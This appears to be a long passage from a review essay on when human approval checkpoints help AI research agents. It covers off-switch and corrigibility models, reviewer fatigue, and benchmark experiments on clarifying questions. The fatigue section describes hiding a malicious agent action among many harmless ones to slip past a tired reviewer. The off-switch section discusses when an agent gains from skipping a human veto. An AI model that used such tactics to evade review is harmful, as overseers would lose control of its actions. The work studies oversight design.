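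The inequality gives an upper limit, so the real value may fall faster. It also assumes that agents cannot undo committed actions, but how far this holds varies a great deal in research. Agents can rerun a regression in minutes, but they cannot recall a questionnaire from 200 companies, and the ion instrument described earlier destroys each spot it measures. In Gulati and colleagues' experiments, the steep early loss for goals showed up clearly on only one of three sets of tasks.

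All this favours settling the goal early, but not necessarily before any work begins, because a manager may find a misreading easier to spot after the agents have looked at the data and drafted a plan. Suppose d is 0.4 before any work, which gives an expected saving of 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2 hours. After a short look at the literature and a draft plan, d might be 0.6 and commitment 0.1, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 9 = 1.62 hours. Halfway through the project, d might be 0.8 and commitment 0.5, which brings the saving back to 1.2 hours. With these invented numbers, the best time is after a brief exploration but before most of the work is done.

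Mistakes in carrying out a plan call for a different schedule of checks, because each new step can introduce a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates where to place checks along a sequence of steps. Each check takes the user time. If it reveals an error, the user goes back to the last confirmed step, inspects the later ones until they find the first mistake, corrects it and waits while the agent redoes the rest. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the shortest expected time.

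In one example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every inspection and repeated step takes equally long. Once the first step is known to be correct, the best schedule is to check after the second and third steps, then run the last two without a check between them. In a trial with 48 people, schedules from this model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end.

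The model does not apply to checking goals. It assumes the starting point is correct, so it never schedules a check before the first step, which is where a misread goal causes harm. It also assumes that users recognise any error they inspect, but a study of national output may contain no faulty step even if the system misread the goal.

### When an agent gains from a veto

Software can force agents to stop at a checkpoint, but some systems leave the decision to the agent. In those systems, it matters whether stopping serves the agent's own objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this choice as a game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. It can act immediately and produce U, switch itself off and produce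 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action only when U is positive. The robot then keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better when the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

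Suppose the agents estimate that a study has a 70% chance of being worth five hours to the manager and a 30% chance of wasting five. Starting at once has an expected value of 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 hours. If the manager can veto the study and always judges correctly, the expected value is 3.5 hours, so the veto is worth 1.5 hours to an agent whose goal is to help.

This gain shrinks if the manager makes mistakes. If they reach the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the study is good or bad, the gain is one hour. At an error rate of 30% it disappears.

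It also shrinks as the agents become more certain. If they are 95% sure the study is good, a perfect veto is worth only a quarter of an hour. With a manager who errs 10% of the time, they would expect to do better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows well enough what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

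They also derive a general formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how fast π rises as U rises, and E denotes the average. The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the person's approval responds to the real value of the action. The second term is the strength of the robot's initial leaning multiplied by the probability that the person overrules it. If the person's decisions are unrelated to U, the first term is zero and their vetoes can only do harm.

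A designer cannot solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, because it no longer knows which action to propose. Too little uncertainty is more worrying for research goals. The robot uses its own beliefs to calculate the gain from asking. If an orchestrator has considered only one reading of the manager's request, it will calculate no gain, however likely it is to be wrong, but a fixed checkpoint would still make it stop.

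*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three assumptions behind the result: that the game has a single round, that the person is rational and that feedback is free. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which an agent learns what a person wants by interacting with them.) Over many rounds, an agent that is told to switch off may infer only that its latest proposal was bad, and stay on to try another. Adding a "wait" response solves this, because the person can then reject one proposal without ending the project. A goal checkpoint likewise needs separate answers for "cancel" and "propose something else".

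Freedman and Gleave also argue that people judge long, conditional plans less reliably than single actions. Breaking a plan into small pieces makes each decision easier but increases the number of requests. If each request carries a penalty, the best agent no longer asks every time. Approving a research goal largely avoids this tradeoff because the goal is short and governs many later actions.

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. In research, the manager knows what the company needs to decide, while the agents know what the data contain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when knowledge is divided like this, always waiting for approval can be a mistake, even if the person is perfectly rational and approval takes no time or effort.

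In their example, a user wants to delete files and knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The assistant knows only whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. Old code on a new system fails harmlessly, but new code on an old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The extra 0.75 comes from running old code on an old system, which has a payoff of 3 and happens a quarter of the time. A user who is always asked refuses old code on an old system because they cannot tell it from new code that would crash the computer.

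Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, or the other can tell it everything, that side can make the decision alone. A manager should therefore choose the goal after seeing the agents' findings about the data, as the researcher does in HLER.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which approval fails because the request conveys too little. A warehouse robot proposes a fast way of taking an item off a shelf, which gains 430 points if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it is damaged. The robot has seen that the shelf is damaged, but the operator cannot inspect it and thinks there is a 30% chance of damage. The operator would let the robot proceed, because the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard,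 the operator treats the request as a warning and stops the robot, but a request made before every action gives no such warning. An agent that already suspects a problem with the research question should therefore state the problem at the checkpoint, not just present the question for approval.

### Attention as a limited supply

So far d has been a fixed number, but it may fall as requests accumulate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer's available time. If ten workers each produce 40 permission prompts an hour and each prompt takes 15 seconds to judge, the reviewer would need 100 minutes every hour.

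*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how a reviewer performs past the limit. A guard, software that scores the risk of each action, sends the riskier actions to the reviewer and lets the others run. The reviewer judges perfectly until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that floor at the 65th request.

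A guard that sends too few actions to the reviewer lets some dangerous ones run without review, while sending too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the guard sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest share to send rose to 72%.

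These results come from a simulation. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand but chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the main finding follows from that choice. If the reviewer never tired, sending every action for review would be safest. Turan also assumes, generously, that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. There is some evidence of a similar pattern in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of agent-written code approved more of it as they gained experience, though this does not show how many errors they missed.

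If Turan's curve does describe the manager, the order of requests matters. Suppose the goal comes up for approval as the 70th request of the day, and fatigue has cut both d and f to a fifth of their earlier values. The expected time saved falls from 1.8 hours to 0.36, and the expected time lost falls from 0.6 hours to 0.32, so the net gain drops from 1.2 hours to about two minutes. The manager may also believe they have checked the goal. These are reasons to ask about the goal before the routine prompts begin, and to send fewer of those prompts.

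Turan's simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until about 100 harmless actions came before it. The same thing can happen in a research project without an attacker, because a request to change the research question may arrive after dozens of download requests.

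Agents compete for a person's attention even if the person never tires. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is sometimes unavailable but always answers correctly. Each agent can search records for the missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on it. If two agents can do nothing until the person answers, and the person is available half the time, the agent whose question is answered second waits two extra periods on average. That delay counts against asking the first question, although a different agent has to wait.

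The best order therefore depends on all the agents that are waiting. In one example, agent A has an urgent question whose answer is probably in the records, and agent B has a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. The person should answer A first. If a third agent arrives with a question that only the person can answer, the person should instead answer B first while A searches the records. The wrong order raised total costs by less than 1% in the first case and about 4% in the second, so a rough priority list may be good enough for a small team.

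Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other useful work can do better by asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works, whereas an agent with nothing else to do may do better by searching first. This finding supports letting agents continue their general reading while the manager considers the goal.

### The numbers that theory cannot supply

The models show which quantities matter and how they interact, but their conclusions depend on measured values. To estimate p, researchers could ask people to write down privately what they mean by a request, then count how often an agent's interpretation differs. The agent's own estimate is not a safe substitute, since Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

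Measuring d requires planting wrong goals, and measuring f requires including correct goals that a reviewer might spoil. Neither can be calculated from approval rates alone. If an experiment included only wrong goals, reviewers who object to everything would score well.

An average d can be misleading when some misreadings are harder to catch than others. In the example with 20% for workers and 10% for the whole economy, a manager might catch 90% of the misreadings about the economy, which are obvious, but only 45% of those about workers. The average is 60%, as in the worked example. If misreadings about workers are also more likely to lead to a bad decision, the checkpoint saves less than the formula suggests.

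Measuring the shape of C requires experiments that supply the same missing fact at different points in otherwise identical runs. The shape will vary with the task, because it depends on how much of their work the agents can reuse.

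## Experiments on when to settle the goal

The commitment model predicts that facts about the goal lose value faster than other facts as a run goes on. Gulati and colleagues, at the consulting firm PwC, tested this by telling agents the same missing fact at different points in a run. They used 84 incomplete requests from an existing collection and compared seven conditions. The agent received the complete request at the start in one condition and never learned what was missing in another. In the other five, the software inserted a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the run. Each model tried each task three times per condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

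The agents could not ask questions in these runs, so the experiment measures how much missing information helps once someone supplies it, regardless of whether an agent would notice that it was missing.

The tasks come from three benchmarks. In the 36 from MCP-Atlas, agents use software tools to find answers; the 30 from TheAgentCompany involve office work in a simulated company, and the 18 from SWE-Bench Pro involve repairing code. None is a research project, and the missing "goal" is typically the item or format the user wants, which is a smaller matter than a research question.

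### The same fact at five points in a run

The table gives the percentage of pairs (one task tried by one model) in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing fact | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use, goal (18 pairs) | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use, input (28) | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
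| Tool use, constraint (23) | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Coding, goal (21) | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Coding, input (24) | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Coding, constraint (31) | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Office work, goal (65) | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Office work, input (50) | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

The clearest result is for goals in the tool-use tasks. Agents that learned the goal at 10% of the run did almost as well as those that knew it from the start. Agents that learned it at 30% lost most of the benefit, and telling agents the goal at 70% or later made no difference.

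One of these tasks asked for data suitable for a spreadsheet. Without further guidance, the models produced JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The user wanted CSV, which spreadsheets open directly. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at the 90% mark, all three had already finished the task in the wrong format.

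The tool-use tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% message arrived after one or two of them. The result suggests that agents can settle on an approach within a few actions. In a research project, this may happen when the orchestrator writes instructions for its workers, which could be minutes into a run that lasts all day. A manager therefore can't assume that the first tenth of a project is available for correcting the goal.

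Lost work is one reason late corrections fail. Gulati and colleagues measured what share of the actions before each message did not appear in runs with the complete request. In the office tasks, this share rose from zero for messages sent 10% of the way through the run to 22% for those sent at 90%. Some of these actions may still have been useful, for example if an agent looked through a database and learned how it was organised.

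Agents may also keep pursuing their first goal after hearing about a new one. *SteerSearch* (2026) describes this problem in search models whose users change the goal partway through, and trains a model to redirect its search while keeping the evidence it has already found. A person may therefore need to check that the agent is pursuing the new goal.

### How far the timing result goes

Gulati and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that input information, such as which database to use, keeps its value until about halfway through a run. In the tool-use tasks, learning the input 30% of the way through raised success from 33% to 36%, an eighth of the improvement that came from knowing it at the start. Learning the goal at the same point still brought a quarter of the possible improvement. The difference is clearer at 10%, when a message about the goal recovered nearly all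 of the possible improvement and a message about the input recovered only about half.

Constraints are harder to assess. In the tool-use tasks, agents that knew the constraint from the start did no better than agents that never learned it, so there was no benefit for a delay to reduce. In the coding tasks, the benefit of learning a constraint declined slowly the later agents learned it.

Gulati and colleagues also write in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. This does not hold for the coding tasks. Agents that learned the goal at 90% succeeded in 71% of pairs, compared with 46% for those that never learned it, and late information about inputs and constraints also helped. In the tool-use tasks, late goal information was useless but not clearly harmful. The main apparent harm came from input information at 90%, where success fell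 from 33% to 25%, a difference of about two pairs.

Code is easy to revise before the final tests, which may explain why late corrections still helped. The method also explains part of the pattern. Gulati and colleagues timed the messages according to how many actions a model needed when it had the complete request. If a coding task needed only one action, all five messages arrived at the same point, which makes late information look as good as early information.

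The groups are also small. The goal results for tool use correspond to 14, 9, 8, 7 and 7 successes out of 18, so the large drop after 10% comes from five pairs. The same few tasks recur with different models. When Gulati and colleagues tested for statistical significance, they found a benefit only in tasks where the missing fact was critical to success. In those tasks, the benefit for goals and constraints lasted until 30% of the run.

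In the office tasks, even agents with the complete request usually failed, so timing could make little difference. Different models tended to succeed on the same office tasks, which Gulati and colleagues take as evidence that the timing effect depends on the tasks rather than the models. But the models would also agree if some tasks were harder than others. The experiment gives good reason to settle a goal before agents choose an approach, but it doesn't establish a deadline that would apply to research.

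### Asking during a research task

In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested letting models ask questions during the research itself. They took 100 detailed requests, each paired with a finished report, and had a language model shorten the requests by 10 to 90%. The paired report represented what the user wanted. Seven models then researched each shortened request, once without interaction and once with permission to ask questions.

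The agents could ask once during planning, up to three times during research and once before writing the report, with one or two questions each time. A simulated user that could see the paired report answered the questions. The score averages five measures of how closely the agent's report resembles the paired one, such as whether similar sentences appear in both and whether the agent's report covers the aspects mentioned in the original request.

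On average, interaction raised the score by 6.39 points out of 100. The score rose in 74.4% of the 700 cases, fell in 19.9% and stayed within half a point in the rest.

| Model | Score without questions | Gain with questions | Average rounds of questions | Tasks with a higher score | Tasks with a lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 3.37 | 1.32 | 63 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.51 | 4.96 | 1.93 | 77 | 18 |
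| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.45 | 6.43 | 3.41 | 72 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | 5.29 | 2.70 | 74 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.55 | 7.97 | 1.08 | 77 | 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 5.71 | 3.10 | 65 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.81 | 10.96 | 4.62 | 93 | 6 |

More questions did not reliably bring larger gains. Grok gained nearly eight points with about one round of questions per task, while Qwen used three rounds and gained less. Asking questions also raised the cost of a report from about $0.99 to $2.22 with Claude, but by only eight cents with Grok.

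The lower scores in a fifth of cases are surprising, since the simulated user knew which report the agent was supposed to match. An agent might ask about a minor point and then give it too much space. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, because the same agent can write different reports from the same request. Feng and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure this variation.

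To study timing, they ran 30 of the tasks with two models and allowed questions at only one stage. In these runs, the software triggered the questions rather than letting the agent decide whether to ask.

| When the agent asked | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| Planning only, one round | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| Research only, up to three rounds | 75.27 | 57.69 |
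| Before writing only, one round | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| All three stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

One round of questions during planning helped both models more than up to three rounds during research. It produced about nine-tenths of the gain from asking at all three stages for Llama but less than half for Gemini, so the later questions were also important for Gemini. With only 30 tasks, the half-point difference between planning and research for Gemini could easily be due to chance.

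Unlike Gulati and colleagues, Feng and colleagues did not hold the information constant. Their agents asked about the outline and key terms during planning, about scope and gaps during research, and about structure and presentation before writing. Planning questions may have helped more because they came early or because they covered more important matters. In practice, the more important matters usually come up early, since a person who wants to settle the key terms will do it at the start.

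The shortened requests also kept the topic and main objective of the originals. One user had asked for an analysis of an anime series covering each significant character's techniques, power level and fate, and the shortened version asked for an overview of the major groups and their representative characters. An agent given the shortened version could miss much of the detail the user wanted but would still write about the right series. The experiment therefore mostly tests coverage and emphasis. Reporting on national output to a manager who asked about companies is a more serious error, and correcting it could raise the score by much more than six points.

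### When the request is already detailed

In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to interview the user before a separate agent begins its research. The model asks up to nine rounds of questions, and another model turns the conversation into a detailed request. The researchers tested this with four commercial research agents on 50 requests they had deliberately made vague. The interviews raised report quality by 2.7 to 8.2 points on a 100-point scale.

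With the original, detailed requests, an interview raised the score only from 45.21 to 46.76. Luo and colleagues explain that these requests already contained most of the requirements, so report quality depended more on searching and reasoning. Without an interview, the detailed requests scored about as high as the best agent did on vague requests after one. This rough comparison suggests that a user who can write a detailed request needs an interview less.

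The manager might achieve the same thing by adding a few lines to the initial request. These could explain that the company has allowed home working for a year and must decide whether to continue, and that the question is whether companies that allow home working produce more per unit of labour cost. Approving the goal would then prevent fewer errors. But a detailed request can still be misleading if the manager specifies the wrong measure.

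As the interview limit rose from three rounds to nine, the interviewer uncovered more of the user's hidden wishes, and the reports improved. At twelve rounds, it learned little more, and the reports got worse. Even after nine rounds, it had uncovered only about 27% of those wishes, and few managers would want to answer nine rounds of questions to get that result.

Poor questions can make the results worse. In a separate test with 50 pairs of real tasks and user profiles, the questions built into Qwen's research product lowered its score for fitting the user from 5.73 to 4.59. With the same research agent, the trained interviewer raised the score to 6.17.

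*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also found that better clarifying questions tended to go with better reports from the Qwen product. The paper gives no figure for the strength of this relationship. The finding does not show that better questions led to better reports, because a familiar topic could make it easier both to ask good questions and to write a good report.

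### Whether agents know when to ask

Gulati and colleagues ran a further 300 sessions in which models doing office tasks could decide whether and when to question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models had been told that important information might be missing and that they should ask for it, so the rates might be lower without that prompting.

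In runs where the models asked questions, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, and Claude 50%. In the tool-use tasks, most of the benefit from goal information would have been gone by then. GPT-5.2 asked more often but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking less is better.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies ambiguities that appear only after a search has begun. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, contains 211 questions, mostly built from Chinese sources, with 463 deliberate ambiguities. Each question requires a chain of searches, and at some steps several answers fit the description. For example, agents looking for "the national survey of home working" might find two surveys and need to know which one the manager meant.

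The models handled these steps in three main ways. They passed 93.4% of the steps when they searched and then asked the user, 56.5% when they guessed without much searching, and 51.9% when they kept searching and then guessed. If an agent finds two matching surveys, reading more about them will not reveal which one the manager meant.

These percentages only roughly measure the effect of asking, because the models chose when to ask. They may have asked more often at steps where the ambiguity was obvious and easy to resolve with a clue, and kept searching at harder ones. The simulated user also always had a suitable clue. Still, the gap of about 40 points appeared in nearly every model.

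Telling models to watch for ambiguity raised their average accuracy on complete questions from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 40.8% to 53.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Models noticed factual errors in a question more easily than unclear criteria. They are therefore more likely to miss the problem in the manager's question, since "productivity" is an unclear criterion and no search result will contradict a wrong reading of it.

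Tao and colleagues provide good evidence for allowing questions after the goal is approved. A person cannot choose between two surveys at the start if nobody yet knows that both exist.

The opposite fault, asking too often, appears in work by Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*. Their system, SteER, divides a request into branches and can pause before exploring them so that the user can select some and add others. When they let a language model decide when to pause, it far exceeded a budget of three pauses per run. They replaced its judgement with a rule that pauses only if the estimated gain exceeds

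cost of a pause = C₀ × (1 + previous pauses ÷ tolerance)

where C₀ is the user's basic dislike of interruptions and the tolerance is roughly the number of questions the user will accept. The system divides the tolerance equally among the main branches and counts pauses separately for each. If C₀ is 0.7 and a branch has a tolerance of one, the first pause costs 0.7 and the second costs 1.4.

The estimated gain from pausing is the work saved on branches the user would drop, minus whatever those branches would have contributed. This estimate works well when some branches are clearly worse than others, but it can miss a serious misreading of the request. Suppose the system lists three branches about national output, all of which look equally valuable, but the manager would have rejected all three and added one about companies. The system expects the manager to keep all three, so it calculates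 no gain from pausing and continues. The formula doesn't include the value of branches the user would add.

In tests on 200 requests, SteER started with one sentence about the user and gathered more information about them during its pauses. Its reports scored 85.70 out of 100 for covering what the user wanted. GPT-Researcher, an open-source system that ran without pauses, scored 74.59 with the same sentence and 79.48 with a full description of the user. The systems differ in other ways, so pausing may not account for the whole difference. But SteER generally scored lower with settings that led to fewer pauses, which suggests that the pauses helped.

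Twelve graduate students also compared finished reports for 20 requests. They preferred SteER's coverage of the user's interests in at least 86% of comparisons. They judged on behalf of invented users and did not see the pauses, so their preferences don't show whether the pauses would have been worth a real user's time.

### Newer and more capable models

Newer models have since replaced all those used in these experiments. Ai and colleagues used GPT-4o for SteER. Feng and colleagues tested models from 2025, as did Gulati and colleagues, who used DeepSeek V3.2 and the three models already named. Tao and colleagues used later models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

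In the study by Feng and colleagues, models that scored lower on their own tended to gain more from questions, with Llama gaining over three times as much as GPT-5.1. This could mean that more capable models need less guidance, perhaps because they are better at guessing what a typical reader wants. But lower-scoring models also have more room to improve. If the trend continues, questions about coverage and emphasis will bring smaller gains with newer models.

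Luo and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that better research agents benefit more from clarification, but their main results show no clear trend. OpenAI's agent scored lowest on vague requests when there were no clarifying questions, and it gained the most from them, 8.2 points. The other three agents started within 0.03 points of each other and gained between 2.7 and 5.9 points.

DiscoBench provides better evidence that capable models can lose a great deal to ambiguity. When Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguities, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose by 40 points, compared with 27 for MiniMax-M2.7, a weaker model. An agent that can complete every other step has more to lose from one wrong guess. Even a more capable agent also cannot work out which kind of productivity the manager means if neither the request nor the company's records reveal it.

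### What simulated users can show

Gulati and colleagues inserted correct information into the run, and the other experiments mostly used simulated users that were told in advance what the user was supposed to want. The results therefore show how much correct information helps and whether agents can use it, but not how often a busy manager would supply it or whether the manager would notice that a proposed question was wrong.

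These experiments help estimate the loss that a correction avoids (L in the earlier formula). They provide little evidence about how often a reviewer catches wrong goals (d) or spoils good ones (f), and they include the cost of the person's time (c) only where the experimenters choose a value for it.

The scoring also tends to favour agents that follow the simulated user's guidance. Feng and colleagues told their simulated user to steer the agent towards the same report that they later used to score its work. In SteER, the simulated user held the scoring checklist, and some of the hidden wishes in *IntentRL* came from the scoring criteria. A real user may not know so clearly what a good report should contain, and may change their mind after reading a draft.

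Feng and colleagues checked whether their simulated user was giving away the report's contents. Another model classified 97.9% of its answers as statements of preference and 2.1% as findings or other content that belonged in the report. The scores also changed little when the simulated user saw only a summary of the report. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gains, but the agent still learned from the answers which subjects the scorer would look for.

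Two people also answered Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions for ten of the tasks. The average score rose from 71.25 without questions to 76.76 with the human answers and 78.42 with the simulated ones. The human answers produced about three-quarters of the gain from the simulated ones. This is encouraging, but ten tasks and two people are too few for a reliable estimate. Both people were answering questions about somebody else's request, which may be harder or easier than answering about their own.

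Other comparisons suggest that a simulated user can sound realistic without behaving like a particular person. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared records of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) had participants read conversations in which a model imitated them. Among other differences, they noted that the model wrote wordier messages and kept insisting on something they would have let go. If simulated users insist where real ones would give up, experiments will overstate how often an agent ends up with the right goal.

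*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes a survey that asks participants whether an agent asked too many questions and how much effort answering took. Such answers could help estimate the burden a checkpoint places on people, which a simulated user cannot experience.

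Approval may be especially hard to simulate. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. In two replays with the same simulated user, one agent delivered image files and the other delivered only prompts for generating them, but the simulated user responded with similar approval to both. If a simulated manager approved a research question as easily, its approval would be weak evidence that the question was right.

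## Experiments comparing approval schedules across a whole research project

Because a research project has to produce its own evidence, a checkpoint near the start comes before there are any conclusions to check, and one near the end may come too late to repair a failed experiment. To compare schedules, researchers have to run the same projects several times with checkpoints in different places. *AutoResearchClaw*, published in May 2026, reports the most detailed comparison of this kind, which used scripted interventions instead of live researchers.

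### Seven schedules for ten topics

The system takes a project through 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the citations. The developers ran ten machine-learning topics once under each of seven schedules, for 70 runs in all. Schedules that covered the same stage received the same guidance there. Each finished paper got a score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance.

| Schedule | Where the guidance came | Finished papers | Mean score | Accepted, share of finished papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
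| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Three gates | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality review | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Six chosen points | The three gates plus hypotheses, analysis of results and paper draft | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
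| Early points only | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late points only | Analysis of results, paper draft, final quality review | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

*AutoResearchClaw* reports acceptance only as a share of finished papers, which overstates the success of a schedule under which many projects fail. The last column instead counts acceptances out of all ten topics. By this count, guidance at late points only is two papers behind the three gates, though the two are level on the paper's measure. The lead of the six chosen points over the every-stage schedule also shrinks to two papers.

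The mean scores also leave out failed projects. If each failed project counts as 1, the lowest possible score, the schedule with six chosen points still has the highest mean, at 6.0, followed by the every-stage schedule (5.2) and the three-gate schedule (5.0). Late guidance alone drops to 3.4, the same as no guidance. The developers also compared the schedules on matched topics, where the six-point schedule scored 3.21 points above no guidance and 2.16 above the every-stage schedule.

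Ten topics is a small sample, however. If the runs are independent, a gap as large as seven acceptances against two would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A gap of seven against five could easily arise by chance.

### Early and late guidance

The developers conclude that early guidance makes a study feasible and late guidance stops the paper from claiming too much. They think the six-point schedule does best because it provides both.

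In topic T02, for example, the agents had planned an experiment with 240 combinations of conditions. Early guidance cut this to 60, which the system could run, and specified suitable statistical tests.

Topic T10 compared methods of cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of a dataset to estimate how well a model will do on new data. Without guidance, the agents tested eight methods and recorded exactly zero bias and zero variance for every one. The paper looked complete but couldn't show which method was better. The system's check for invented numbers passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements. Under the six-point schedule, the agents received guidance to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one fitted the time limit, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. The agents then found differences among nine procedures,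 and the paper's score rose from 4 to 8.

T10 shows that the right instruction can rescue a study, but the instruction did not have to come from a person. During the unattended run, another automatic check had already flagged the conditions as identical, but the system continued. A rule that stopped the run at this warning might have been enough. *AutoResearchClaw* does not specify whether the developers wrote the guidance before or after seeing the unattended runs. If they wrote it afterwards, they had the benefit of hindsight.

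The results for all ten topics give the explanation only partial support. If early guidance made studies feasible, more projects should have finished with it. Eight finished with early guidance alone, the same number as with no guidance. Pooling the schedules gives a more favourable picture. Of the 40 projects with guidance on both literature and experiment design, 36 finished, compared with 14 of the 20 that had no early guidance. (This leaves out the phase-boundary schedule, since the paper doesn't list its eight stages.)

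The late-only schedule shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. It was identical to the unattended schedule until the analysis of results, yet two fewer projects finished. Of the 13 failures across all schedules, 11 came at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper if the experiments have produced no usable measurements. Late guidance is very unlikely to have caused a lack of measurements, although it might occasionally have sent the agents back to redo an experiment. The gap of two projects is therefore probably due to chance, and other gaps of that size could be too.

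The comparison between the three gates and the early-only schedule is the most relevant to the question of goals. Both included guidance on literature and experiment design. The early-only schedule added guidance on hypotheses, while the three gates added a final quality review. All ten projects finished with the three gates, and eight finished with the early-only schedule. The final review comes after the draft, so it cannot explain the difference. Either the guidance on hypotheses did some harm or the difference is again due to chance, so there is no sign here that this guidance helped.

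### The same six points with different scores

The every-stage schedule included all six chosen points, so it should have received the same guidance at those points, but it scored two points lower on average. The developers say this is because approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information".

Approval fatigue cannot be the cause, because no person reviewed anything. The inserted approvals may have distracted the language model or led it to move on too quickly. The developers could have tested this by adding empty approvals to the six-point schedule and changing nothing else.

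The six-point schedule's success may also be partly due to SmartPause, an included feature that adds stops when the system is uncertain. *AutoResearchClaw* reports 19 interventions for this schedule and 29 for the every-stage schedule in its text, but 6 and 23 in its results table. If the 19 includes the extra pauses, the most successful schedule used many more interventions than its six points suggest.

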